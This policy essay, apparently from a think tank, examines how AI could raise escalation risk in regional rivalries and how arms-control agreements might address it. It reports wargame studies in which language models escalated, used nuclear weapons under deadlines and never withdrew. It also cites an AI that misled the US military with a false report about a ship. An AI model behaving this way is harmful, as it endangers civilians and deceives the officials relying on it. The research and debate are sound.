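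Strategic nuclear attacks were rare but did occur. Models sometimes reduced the violence, but none ever accommodated its opponent or withdrew. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. Deadlines also changed the results sharply. Against the other models, Claude won every game without a deadline but only a third of the games with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and 75% with one. Payne describes one model that seemed passive in open-ended games but would use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline threatened it with defeat. If AI advice in a real crisis followed that pattern, a government losing a short war could get its most aggressive recommendations when it had the least time to question them.

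Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, tested a wider range of models with a simpler method in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They used 151 short scenarios with fixed answers, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They varied which real country was making the decision and sometimes added that its survival was at stake. Eight American and Chinese models answered each version five times, with the options in random order, which produced about 380,000 responses.

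In the escalation scenarios, ERNIE chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use least often, in 8% of its answers, and GLM most often, in 23%. Both models are Chinese, and nearly all of GLM's nuclear choices were threats. Google's Gemini had the highest rate of choosing no escalation, at 58%, but also the highest rate of choosing nuclear use, at 1.9%. The added sentences about survival and nuclear strikes made three of the eight models choose nuclear options more often.

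Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when the acting country was North Korea. This may reflect North Korea's reputation in their training data, or a weak state may have more reason to make nuclear threats. The benchmark has no correct answers, so it cannot show which explanation is right. South Korean planners who asked a model to predict what the North would do would therefore be unable to tell a realistic forecast from a stereotype.

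The models often gave inconsistent answers to the same prompt. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and at least four agreed on 67%. On the remaining third, where at most three agreed, any two answers were more likely to differ than to match. A government that asked only once would not know whether it had received the model's usual recommendation. Asking several times would reveal the disagreement, but consistent answers can also be wrong.

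The two experiments may not predict the advice a real leader would receive. Payne's models made the decisions, while a real AI adviser would have to persuade people who could question or ignore it. Every game also had a winner, which may have encouraged the models to keep fighting. Jensen and colleagues gave the models a fixed list of answers and say they did not intend to reproduce how governments would use them. A real adviser could suggest a telephone call, a partial withdrawal or a delay. Governments may also use newer models with different instructions, and Jensen and colleagues found that choices varied by model and, for some models, with the wording of the question.

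Neither experiment directly tests catalytic escalation. The countries in Payne's experiment were superpowers loosely based on those of the Cold War. Jensen and colleagues left present-day alliances out of their scenarios so they could put different countries in the same situation. The results therefore do not show whether a model advising Pakistan would recommend a nuclear signal to bring in Washington, or whether a model advising Washington would recognise one. Researchers could test this by adding a patron to the game and telling only some of the clients that it might rescue them.

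Human players would make such a test more useful. Both papers cite work by Max Lamparth and colleagues, who gave language models and national security experts the same US–China crisis and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts. Teams of officials could play a regional crisis with and without a model's advice, which would show whether they followed the advice, used it to justify what they already wanted, or rejected it.

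### The odds over ten years

An invented example shows how a small risk grows when several rivalries continue for years. Suppose that each rivalry has a 2% chance every year of drawing American and Chinese forces into a direct confrontation. The chance that a given rivalry does so at least once in ten years is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%.

With four independent rivalries, the chance of at least one confrontation is

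1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 55%.

The second figure assumes that crises in different regions are independent of one another, which is unrealistic. India takes part in two of the rivalries, and the United States would be involved in any war in Korea, as it already is in Iran. The war with Iran has also used up American munitions that would be needed in Korea. If the US military used the same faulty software in several regions, it could make similar mistakes in all of them.

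When crises tend to happen together, the chance of at least one crisis within ten years falls, but several at once become more likely. If all four rivalries always erupted in the same year, the ten-year chance would be only 18%, but each confrontation would involve all four. Two or more rivalries would then erupt in the same year once in 50 years, compared with only about once in 430 years if the rivalries were independent.

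The risk is also unlikely to stay at 2% every year. After a near miss, governments might improve their procedures. For example, the United States could label AI-assisted intelligence. But governments might instead conclude that the danger was exaggerated and take a greater risk the next time.

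## Agreements between regional rivals and what they could do for AI

Regional rivals can lower the risk of an accidental war without settling their dispute. They can give each other notice of tests, agree not to attack certain sites, or keep a telephone line open between their armies. India and Pakistan have several of these confidence-building measures. India and China have a series of border accords, and the two Koreas had a military agreement that collapsed. These agreements do not cover AI, but governments could adapt some of their terms to it.

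### The pact on nuclear sites

After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Pakistan feared that India would attack its uranium enrichment plants in the same way. India worried that Pakistan would use its new American F-16s against Indian nuclear sites (Akhtar and Neog, *Through the Sands of Time*, 2024). At a meeting in Vienna in 1983, Pakistan's chief nuclear scientist warned his Indian counterpart that Pakistan would answer an attack by striking nuclear facilities in Mumbai (Mehmood, *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack*, 2024). In December 1985 the two countries' leaders publicly promised not to attack each other's nuclear sites. The countries held three rounds of talks to turn the promise into a treaty, which they signed on 31 December 1988.

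The agreement, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988), has only three articles. Neither country may take or encourage any action aimed at destroying or damaging a nuclear installation in the other. The ban covers reactors, fuel and enrichment plants, and stores of radioactive material, whether civilian or military. Every 1 January, each country tells the other the latitude and longitude of these sites.

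The treaty has no provision for inspections. Pakistan wanted a clause on regular contacts but dropped it because India suspected that Pakistan would use it to press for inspections. Mehmood argues that a country may leave a site off its list without breaking the treaty, because the text does not require a complete list. But the ban covers "any" installation, so an attack on an unlisted site might still be a violation. Mehmood lists this as a question the two governments have yet to settle.

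The lists are also imprecise. In 1999, the only year whose lists are public, both countries gave locations in degrees and minutes, without seconds. Mehmood calculates that a site could be anywhere within a circle with a radius of up to 6 kilometres, an area of about 113 square kilometres. The other side can use the lists to avoid these areas, but the coordinates are little help in aiming a missile.

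The pact survived the fighting of May 2025, and no public evidence shows that either country attacked a nuclear installation during it. On 1 January 2026, diplomats exchanged the lists simultaneously in Islamabad and New Delhi (Pakistan Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Annual exchange of lists of nuclear installations and facilities*, 2026). It was the 35th exchange in a row (News On AIR, *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement*, 2026).

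The pact's effect is harder to judge. The analyst Toby Dalton considers it largely symbolic. Mehmood replies that it let both countries relax the air defences around their nuclear sites, and that a commander now needs political permission to attack one. But he infers much of this, because alert levels and war plans are secret. Both countries also have selfish reasons to comply, since an attack could spread radiation across the border and provoke a strike in return. Akhtar and Neog attribute the pact's long life to its narrow aim. These selfish reasons have probably helped it last as much as its wording has.

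### Missile tests, accidents and hotlines

In October 2005 India and Pakistan agreed to warn each other before testing ballistic missiles. The terms appear in the Stimson Center's *Agreement Between India And Pakistan On Pre-Notification Of Flight Testing* (2012). A country must give at least three days' notice of a five-day period in which it plans a test. The launch site must be at least 40 kilometres from the border or the Line of Control, and the planned impact area at least 70 kilometres away. Each side can check much of this with its own radar, because a launch is hard to hide. The agreement renews itself every five years unless either country objects.

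The agreement covers only ballistic missiles fired from land or sea at targets on the surface. Arms Control Today notes that this leaves out cruise missiles, which are powered throughout their flight and can manoeuvre. Pakistan had tested its first cruise missile less than two months before the signing. A Pakistani embassy official said that both countries had reservations about going further.

The 2007 *Agreement between the Republic of India and the Islamic Republic of Pakistan*, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, covers nuclear accidents. Each country must notify the other immediately of an accident "relating to nuclear weapons" that could spread radiation across the border or create a risk of nuclear war. It must also act in ways that make its behaviour less likely to be misread. No outside body checks whether a country reports everything it should. Unlike the missile-test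 agreement, this one lapses after five years unless both sides agree to extend it.

The 2007 agreement names two hotlines for urgent messages. One connects the armies' heads of operations, and Akhtar and Neog date it to 1965. In August 2005 the governments decided to upgrade it and to open another between their foreign secretaries, according to Rediff's *Indo-Pak to notify before missile tests* (2005). In May 2025 the army hotline was of little use at first. India's head of operations later said that he had tried to explain the opening strikes to his Pakistani counterpart, who rebuffed him and warned of a severe response. Three days later, when both governments wanted to stop, the two officers used the hotline to arrange the ceasefire.

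As of 2024, India and Pakistan had agreed on only four nuclear confidence-building measures in 40 years, none of them after 2007, according to the Stimson Center's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Between India and Pakistan*. In 1999 the two countries recognised the need for a body to review how their agreements were working, but they never created one.

### The missile that landed in Pakistan

On 9 March 2022 an Indian BrahMos cruise missile flew about 124 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. Pakistan's military announced the incident the next day. India acknowledged it on 11 March and blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. That August the Indian air force dismissed three officers for departing from standard procedures.

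Pakistani officials complained that India had not used the hotline to warn them, but no agreement clearly required India to do so. The missile-test agreement did not apply, because BrahMos is a cruise missile and the launch was not a test. The accident agreement covers only accidents relating to nuclear weapons, and it may not have been in force. The extension announced in Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *India responds positively to Pakistan's proposal for extension in the bilateral Agreement* (2017) ran until 2022. Unless the governments renewed it again, the agreement had lapsed about two weeks before the launch.

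The incident ended peacefully mainly because Pakistan waited. The two countries were not in a crisis, a single missile made little sense as an attack, and it did almost no damage. If the same missile had strayed on the night of 9–10 May 2025, Pakistan would have had good reason to think it was part of the Indian attack. An automated air-defence system would have been even less likely to treat it as an accident, because the missile's path looked like that of a real attack.

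### The border accords between India and China

India and China signed their main border accords between 1993 and 2013. In 1993 they promised not to use force, and to respect the Line of Actual Control (LAC) until they settled the border. Under a 1996 agreement, the two armies should avoid exercises near the LAC with more than one division, about 15,000 troops, and must give notice of those with more than about 5,000. It also bars combat aircraft from flying within 10 kilometres of the line, and bars either side from opening fire or setting off explosives within 2 kilometres. A 2005 protocol set out how patrols should behave when they meet, and in 2013 the two countries agreed not to follow each other's patrols in disputed places.

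Under these accords, local commanders from India and China meet to discuss complaints, and each side can ask for clarification, but neither inspects the other. These checks are weak because the two countries disagree on where the Line of Actual Control is. Under the 1996 agreement, full implementation depends on a common understanding of the line, but the two countries exchanged maps only of its less disputed middle section.

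The accords partly failed in 2020. Their limits on troops did not stop the two armies from massing forces before the Galwan clash, and India accused China of breaking the accords. In the clash, soldiers killed each other with clubs and stones but did not shoot, and India's foreign minister cited the accords to explain why. The rule on firearms may therefore have kept the clash from becoming a gun battle. That September, shots were fired on the LAC for the first time in 45 years, and each army blamed the other.

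Drones and robots would strain the accords further. The ban on opening fire should apply to robots as much as to soldiers, but the 5,000-troop threshold for exercises makes less sense when a few hundred soldiers can operate many drones.

### The Korean military agreement

On 19 September 2018 North and South Korea agreed to stop artillery drills and large field exercises within 5 kilometres of the line that divides them. They also created no-fly zones. Unlike the older Asian accords, the agreement set a limit specifically for drones, which had to stay 10 kilometres from the line in the west and 15 kilometres in the east.

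The agreement included some on-site inspection. Each side removed 11 guard posts from the demilitarised zone, and in December 2018 soldiers crossed the demarcation line to check the other side's work. Critics in South Korea later alleged that the North had left underground rooms intact. The joint military committee that was supposed to handle disputes never met.

The agreement lasted about five years. North Korea sent drones into the South in December 2022, and one reached Seoul. When the North launched a spy satellite in November 2023, the South suspended the no-fly zone to resume surveillance near the line. The North then abandoned the whole agreement and began rebuilding its guard posts. South Korea suspended the rest in June 2024, after the North sent over balloons full of rubbish. President Lee promised in August 2025 to restore the agreement in stages.

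South Korea lost more from the no-fly zone than North Korea did, because it relied more on aircraft and drones to watch the other side's artillery. AI would increase that loss, since software that can recognise a gun or a missile launcher makes each surveillance flight more valuable. An agreement to limit drones therefore needs to give the side with better sensors something in return.

### What Israel and Iran lack

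Israel and Iran have no comparable agreement. Iran does not recognise Israel, and the two countries have had no diplomatic relations since 1979. They have no embassies through which to exchange lists, no military hotline and no regular meetings between officers. They have to send messages through other governments, which adds delay and may change the meaning.

They also lack the shared vulnerability that brought India and Pakistan together in 1988, when each had nuclear sites that the other could reach. Israel has treated attacks on an enemy's nuclear sites as a way to protect itself, so a non-attack pact would take away an option it values and has used. A private channel for reporting stray drones would be a much smaller commitment, but even that would require one of the two governments to accept messages from the other.

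### Two positions on autonomous weapons

India and Pakistan disagree about international rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. Khan writes that Pakistan wants a legally binding treaty and argues that unrestricted autonomy is destabilising, especially between long-standing rivals. India prefers to rely on existing humanitarian law and non-binding norms. In December 2023 it was one of four countries to vote against a UN General Assembly resolution that called for the secretary-general to report on the subject.

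India's and Pakistan's positions match their interests. A ban would help Pakistan by limiting a technology in which India can outspend it. India also has to think about China, which a bilateral agreement with Pakistan would not restrain. Both governments may still be sincere. Topychkanov notes that in 1988, before both countries tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, India itself warned the Conference on Disarmament that command systems were in danger of becoming "increasingly automated".

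The specialists in Topychkanov's 2020 volume were similarly divided. Some wanted a binding international agreement on military AI, while others thought regional confidence-building was more realistic and could start with talks on nuclear doctrine. Two Pakistani analysts writing in The News also called for bilateral talks on AI in command and control. India and Pakistan could adopt regional measures without first resolving their dispute over a treaty.

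### Testing the proposals

A government has less reason to keep an agreement if cheating is useful and hard to detect. Suppose that cheating brings a gain *G*, that the rival has a chance *d* of discovering it, and that discovery costs the cheater *L*. Cheating looks worthwhile if

*G* > *d* × *L*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that *G* is 2 and *L* is 20. If the chance of discovery is 90%, the expected loss is 18, which is more than *G*, so cheating makes no sense. If the chance is 5%, the expected loss is 1, which is less than *G*, so the government cheats. Bombing a reactor resembles the 90% case, while changing a computer program's settings is closer to the 5% case.

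The table compares five possible measures on three criteria. Khan proposed versions of the hotline, the pause-and-verify rule and the nuclear pledge in March 2026. The other two measures adapt the 1988 pact and the existing rules on tests and exercises.

| Measure | Can the rival check it? | Military cost | Motive to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of data centres exempt from attack | A bombing is visible; hacking and the use of a site are not | High if the list protects military computing | Strong |
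| Notice of large autonomous exercises | Mostly, if the rule counts vehicles | Low | Moderate, to hide new tactics or achieve surprise |
| Drone-incident hotline | It knows whether a call came, but not whether the caller told the truth | Low | Strong if the drone was on a secret mission |
| Pause-and-verify rule for air defence | Hardly at all | Low against slow drones; high against fast missiles | Strong in wartime |
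| Human control over nuclear launch | No | Low in peacetime | Stronger if leaders fear a surprise attack on themselves |

### Why data centres are harder to list than reactors

The advantages of the 1988 pact would be hard to reproduce in a list of protected data centres, although Iran's attacks on Amazon's sites in 2026 make such a list seem attractive.

A data centre is harder to define than a reactor because it can be anything from a room of office servers to a campus with thousands of AI chips. A treaty could cover only data centres above a certain electricity supply, but some of the most important military computers might fall below that threshold. A data centre's use can also change within minutes, for example from processing hospital records to selecting military targets, and satellite images would not show the change.

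The 1988 pact avoids this problem by protecting nuclear sites whatever their purpose. India and Pakistan could accept that because a uranium plant has little effect on a four-day battle, whereas a computer that tracks aircraft could affect it immediately. If a list protected every large data centre, each army would be tempted to move its software into one. If it protected only civilian sites, somebody would have to check what they were running, and the two countries have never accepted such inspections.

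Rough coordinates would not work well either. A circle of 113 square kilometres around a data centre in Mumbai or Karachi would enclose whole districts, perhaps including military headquarters. The countries would have to give exact addresses. This would reveal little about commercial sites, since many of their addresses are already public, but a government would be reluctant to disclose the addresses of its own computing centres.

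The danger of fallout also gives both sides a reason to spare reactors even without a treaty, but attacks on data centres carry no such danger. Pakistan has rejected a broader list before. India proposed in January 1994, and again in October 1998, that the pact also cover cities and economic targets. Mehmood explains that Pakistan relies on the threat to such targets to make up for its weaker conventional forces. In 1994 Pakistan replied that India should first pull back troops, long-range artillery and some aircraft and missiles, which India would not do. Pakistan would probably see a list of data centres as a new version of the same proposal, especially as India has more of them to protect.

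A short, voluntary list might avoid some of these objections. Each government could name a few sites that run banking, hospital or emergency services, and declare that they do no military work. The promise not to attack these sites could cover only physical attacks, including attacks on their power supply. Targeting software could then flag any proposed strike on a listed address. The list would need frequent updates, because outdated information can lead to deadly strikes, as the one on the school in Minab may have shown. The 1988 pact already requires notice "whenever there is any change", as well as every January.

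Hacking is harder to restrict by agreement. Mehmood suggests a separate ban on disruptive cyberattacks against nuclear sites, and Khan proposes an informal understanding to leave alone the infrastructure near nuclear command systems. Both ideas are easier to negotiate than protection for data centres, because they stay close to a promise the two countries already keep. But a spy who enters a network to read files often gains the access needed to damage it. Mehmood therefore suggests that the governments discuss whether to tolerate spying that does not prepare for an attack.

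### Exercises, drones and air defence

A rule about autonomous exercises could require notice when more than a fixed number of uncrewed vehicles operate within a certain distance of the border. It should apply whether or not the vehicles are autonomous, because an observer cannot tell whether a person or a program is steering a drone. The rule could be modelled on the three-day warning for missile tests, and it might cover events like Pakistan's Golden Eagle exercise in February 2026. Giving notice would not reveal how the software worked, so neither army would lose much, and a neighbour would be less likely to mistake a large drill for an attack.

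Khan's drone hotline would give the two armies a dedicated channel for finding out who sent a drone and why. She argues that existing hotlines assume people have time to work this out, while future incidents may involve swarms or false radar tracks. The 2022 BrahMos accident suggests that the armies would also need a rule about when to call, such as within ten minutes of losing control of a missile or a military drone. That missile was in the air for less than seven minutes, so the call would have come after the crash, but Pakistan would have known that the launch was an accident before it chose a response.

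Such a hotline could soon get too many calls to be useful. On the Punjab frontier alone, border guards seized roughly four drones every five days in 2024, many of them probably sent by smugglers. The armies could reserve the hotline for military drones and leave the rest to border forces. It would still depend on both sides being honest. In May 2025 Pakistan denied for two days that it was sending drones into India, and a special hotline would not have changed that.

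Khan's pause-and-verify rule would require a second confirmation before an automated air-defence system adds new targets during an unclear alert. The risk of waiting depends on the target's speed. In a 30-second pause, a drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers 1.5 kilometres, while a BrahMos missile at nearly three times the speed of sound covers almost 30. A gun crew could often wait that long before firing at the drone, but might lose its only chance to hit the missile. The rule would be more practical if it applied only to slow objects and allowed immediate fire at anything fast and close to a defended site.

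Neither country could verify the other's pause, but each has its own reason to adopt one. On 27 February 2019, during an air battle with Pakistan, Indian air defences shot down one of India's own helicopters and killed the six people on board and a civilian on the ground. A pause that prevents such mistakes would be worth having even if the enemy did not adopt one. Khan also suggests that, after an incident, each side should tell the other what its systems engaged and what they misidentified. That would be riskier, because it could show an enemy how to deceive the systems.

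### Human control over nuclear launch

A joint pledge that people will decide on any nuclear launch is the easiest of these measures for India and Pakistan to sign. Khan finds that neither has indicated support for handing the decision to a machine. But the pledge would be impossible to verify, since a government would have to reveal the most secret parts of its command system to prove its compliance.

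The pledge would mean more if the text defined human control. An officer who has a few seconds to approve a computer's recommendation is in control on paper but may not be making a real decision. The two countries could promise to require more than one person to approve a launch and not to rely on a single automated warning. Outsiders still could not check compliance, but officials would have a written standard to cite if a commander proposed a faster system.

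The same pledge would be harder to obtain in Korea because North Korea's 2022 law provides for an automatic strike. Kim Jong Un could sign a promise of human control and argue that an officer carrying out a preset plan satisfies it. A stricter definition would require the officer to be free to refuse, which would weaken the threat the law is meant to make.

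## What restraint between the United States and China would leave uncovered

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people must decide on any use of nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. India and Pakistan would be following their example if they promised to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches. Since the 2024 agreement, the United States and China have begun regular talks on AI, but they have not agreed to limit the models they train, to stop sabotaging each other's projects or to restrict what they supply to other countries. None of their agreements binds the regional states.

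### What the two governments have agreed

In September 2026 the two countries held their first AI dialogue within their regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue. During Xi's state visit to Washington that month, the governments agreed to continue it and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because that is President Trump's preferred name for AI, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains, so the name does not mean that the talks are about the superintelligence that MAIM is meant to deter.

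The United States and China have not yet agreed which incidents should trigger the incident channel. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. He expects one trigger to be an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gives the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. It is less clear whether the channel would have covered the false report about a Chinese cargo ship, because the AI misled the US military but harmed nobody directly.

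Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions". China's foreign ministry said only that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Lonergan noted a year earlier that the two countries had struggled to agree on what human control of AI-enabled weapons means.

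Even a clear rule between the United States and China would not cover the other states that may be most tempted to break it. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep humans in charge of launches, because automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. They cite the Soviet "dead hand", a system for launching missiles if an attack killed the leadership. North Korea's law on automatic retaliation suggests that it also fears losing its leadership in an attack.

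United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, but neither government appears to have published results by early December. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, listed the aims as a common system for grading risks, rules on what to report and how quickly, and a greater voice for other countries. Bessent also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. Indian or South Korean developers would have no duty to follow whatever the two governments agreed.

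Chan calls an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Any cap on training, ban on sabotage or limit on exports is therefore hypothetical for now.

### A cap on frontier training

If the United States and China agreed to cap the computing power used to train any model, India and South Korea could continue their own programmes. South Korea would benefit more, because its frontier programme aims to match the best Chinese open models and the cap would slow those models' improvement. India is too far behind for this to make much difference soon. However, both countries need American chips, so Washington could impose the cap on both by refusing to sell them chips.

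Pakistan, Israel, Iran and North Korea have no known frontier project to give up. Israel could keep its targeting software and might get more computing power for it, since American companies could use chips freed from training to run existing models. Pakistan could keep linking its radars and drones. Iranian and North Korean hackers could keep using open-weight models they had already downloaded. All four states could also improve an old model by training it on their own data or connecting it to other software, which takes far less computing power than training a frontier model.

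A cap would mainly slow the spread of new hacking abilities, which are the strongest reason for regional militaries to want frontier models. It would have little effect on the drones, air defences and targeting systems those militaries already use.

### A twelve-month pause

An invented example shows how a temporary halt might affect countries outside it. Suppose that the United States and China stop training for twelve months, while a group of followers continues. The followers start four months behind, which was roughly the average lag of open-weight models in early 2026. If they advance at a fraction *r* of the frontier's earlier pace, their gap after *t* months is

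4 − *r* × *t*.

The table gives each gap in months of progress at the frontier's earlier pace. The last row starts from a gap of 18 months instead of four.

| Follower | Starting gap | Pace, *r* | Position after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues at full speed | 4 months | 1 | 8 months ahead, having caught up after 4 |
| Continues at half speed | 4 months | 0.5 | 2 months ahead, having caught up after 8 |
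| Depends on Chinese releases, which also stop | 4 months | 0 | Still 4 months behind |
| Has its own weaker programme | 18 months | 0.5 | 12 months behind |

A follower four months behind would catch up within the pause if it kept advancing at no less than a third of the earlier pace. It would probably slow down as it approached the frontier, because followers learn from the leaders' published methods and can train on their models' answers, and there would be less left to copy. The United States and China could use the pause to buy chips and plan their next models, so any follower that overtook them might not stay ahead for long.

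The third row is the most realistic for most regional states. Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models, and the pause would apply to those companies. If a state relied on downloading their models, its AI would be no more capable at the end of the year than at the start.

The pause, though meant to slow a race between the great powers, could also widen the gap between regional rivals. If South Korea were the country in the last row and North Korea had only old downloaded models, South Korea would gain six months on the North. India and Pakistan would stay level if both depended on the same Chinese releases, but India's own programme might give it a small advantage.

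### A ban on sabotaging AI projects

The United States and China could instead promise not to attack each other's AI projects, but this would leave regional states free to sabotage their rivals. Iran could attack Amazon's sites in the Gulf again, and Israel could bomb whatever Sharif University rebuilds. North Korean hackers could target South Korea's new models. India and Pakistan could attack each other's data centres, which their pact on nuclear sites doesn't cover. China could also sabotage an Indian frontier project unless the promise covered other countries' projects too.

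Data centres abroad would be hard to cover. If the ban applied only to American and Chinese territory, it would not protect the planned AI campus in Abu Dhabi. If it applied to all American-owned projects, Washington might expect Beijing to restrain Iran, over which China has only limited influence. China could reasonably refuse to take responsibility for an Iranian attack it had not ordered.

A great power could also break the ban quietly by helping a client carry out the sabotage, as the United States apparently helped Israel with Stuxnet. That worm also infected computers in Indonesia and India, so malicious code aimed at one country can spread to others outside the rivalry. If an Israeli worm aimed at Iran reached a Chinese laboratory, Beijing would have to judge whether Washington was involved. Washington could face the same question about Beijing if North Korean hackers, some of whom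 have worked from China, damaged an American project.

A ban on sabotage would also remove the threat that MAIM relies on. If the two governments wanted to cap training as well, they would need another way to detect and punish cheating, probably including inspections of data centres in other countries.

### Limits on exporting models and weapons

Export limits would affect regional wars more directly. Pakistan could lose access to Chinese fighters, missiles and any live intelligence China provides. Israel could lose access to American munitions and cloud services. India and South Korea would have trouble building large models without American chips. Iran and North Korea would lose less, because both make their own weapons and Russia would be outside the agreement.

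Other suppliers could fill some of the gaps. Turkey could still deliver attack drones to Pakistan, and Israel could still sell drones to India. All six states would also keep the weapons, software and data they already had, which a supplier can rarely take back. Open-weight models are especially hard to withhold because anyone can download them. To keep new ones from Iran or North Korea, China would have to stop its companies from publishing them.

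Earlier limits on missile exports left other suppliers free to sell. In 1987 the United States and six allies agreed to restrict exports of missiles and missile technology. Washington put sanctions on China in 1991 and 1993 for supplying Pakistan with M-11 missile technology, and China promised to limit such sales. But North Korea, which had made no such promise, sold Nodong missile technology to Pakistan and Iran. Small drones are easier to make than ballistic missiles, so replacement suppliers would probably appear sooner.

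A great power may also drop the limits it has set for a client state when it needs that state's help. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in April 1979 because of its uranium enrichment programme. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Washington wanted Pakistan's help against the Soviets. In 1981 the United States and Pakistan agreed on a six-year aid package worth $3.2 billion, although Pakistan had not stopped enriching uranium.

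### How regional states could upset an agreement

Regional states could undermine a cap simply by hosting data centres. Forecasts suggested that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from data centres rented abroad, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington. Another 7% would come from smuggled chips, as The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports. American rules introduced in November restrict such rentals, but a cap that counted only chips inside China could still miss much of the computing power that Chinese companies use.

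The same applies to American companies abroad. The planned Abu Dhabi campus would have more than five times the capacity of the largest AI data centre operating in 2026. Washington could order American companies to obey a cap wherever they worked, but China would want proof that they had. Inspectors would need the host's permission to enter, so a country such as South Korea or the United Arab Emirates could ask for chips or protection in return. But hosts cannot easily hide sites of this size, and the United States and China could refuse to supply a host that kept inspectors out.

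A regional state could also give a great power a reason to leave the agreement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the usual case for racing, which they reject, as a table of payoffs. Each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced than if both did.

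They argue that racing is much more dangerous than this table implies, so suppose that racing alone is worth only 2.5 to China. China would then prefer restraint as long as the United States also held back, because mutual restraint is worth 3. Now suppose that South Korea kept training and shared its results with the United States, and that this reduced the value of restraint for China to 2. China would do better to race, even though Washington had kept its promise. The added figures are invented, but the Soviet Union had a similar worry about America's nuclear allies.

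### British and French missiles

Britain and France had their own nuclear weapons during the Cold War, and Soviet negotiators argued that these should count on the American side. In 1972, the Soviet Union declared that the first agreement to limit strategic missiles would allow it to build more missile submarines if America's allies expanded their fleets. The United States rejected the claim but signed the agreement.

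The dispute returned in the early 1980s, during talks on medium-range missiles in Europe. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, offered to keep no more of these missiles there than Britain and France had, 162 by the Soviet count, while the United States would have none. Washington replied that it could not negotiate over its allies' independent forces. The Soviet delegation walked out in November 1983, when new American missiles began to arrive in Europe. Mikhail Gorbachev dropped the demand to count British and French missiles in 1986. The following year, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that eliminated their own land-based missiles of this class and did not cover British or French forces.

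China could make a similar demand about American allies that train large models. South Korea would be the obvious candidate because of its frontier programme. The Cold War suggests such a demand would delay an agreement but not necessarily prevent one. Moscow could drop its demand partly because the British and French arsenals were much smaller than its own. A Korean model that came close to the frontier might worry Beijing more, because the United States could copy it in minutes.

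Countries outside an agreement can also weaken it after it takes effect. The United States left the 1987 treaty in 2019 mainly over a missile that it accused Russia of testing in violation of the treaty. But American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build missiles that the treaty prohibited the United States from having.

### When a regional crisis interrupts the talks

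The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan damaged two kinds of restraint. It led the United States to restore aid to Pakistan, and it led President Jimmy Carter to ask the Senate in January 1980 to delay its vote on SALT II, a new treaty limiting strategic weapons. The Senate never approved the treaty, but the United States and the Soviet Union broadly kept to its limits until 1986, so a crisis can end negotiations without ending restraint.

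The AI talks may be easy to interrupt because they are attached to trade negotiations. China's Commerce Ministry said the November chip rules broke understandings between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures. The current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. A war in Korea or a clash with a Chinese ship near Iran could add a security dispute to these economic ones.

So far the talks have held up fairly well. China extended its pause on some mineral export controls on 24 November despite the new chip rules. The two countries planned to meet again in Miami on 14–15 December, as Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* reported. The war with Iran did not prevent the September agreement or the Shenzhen meeting. Trump presented the war as an area of common interest, saying that both countries wanted energy to flow through the Strait of Hormuz, according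 to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. But China was not fighting in that war, and a crisis in Korea, where the two powers have treaties with opposite sides, would be a harder test.

### Could two powers bind everyone else?

One view is that gaps in an agreement matter little because the United States and China hold most of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had roughly 75% of the computing power in known AI supercomputers and China had roughly 15%. If both stopped, nobody else could soon train a model at the scale they had planned. They could also refuse to sell chips to a country that tried.

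Their control is less complete than these figures suggest. Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, with Dutch machines and largely South Korean memory. Washington has considerable influence over these suppliers, but Beijing has less, so enforcement would depend heavily on the United States and its partners. South Korea, for example, might be asked to help enforce a cap on its own AI programme.

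The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the closest precedent for two rivals trying to bind everyone else. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of it in 1967. The treaty allows nuclear weapons only to the five countries that had tested one before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. The other members promise not to acquire them, and in return they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five will negotiate towards disarmament. Nearly every country has joined.

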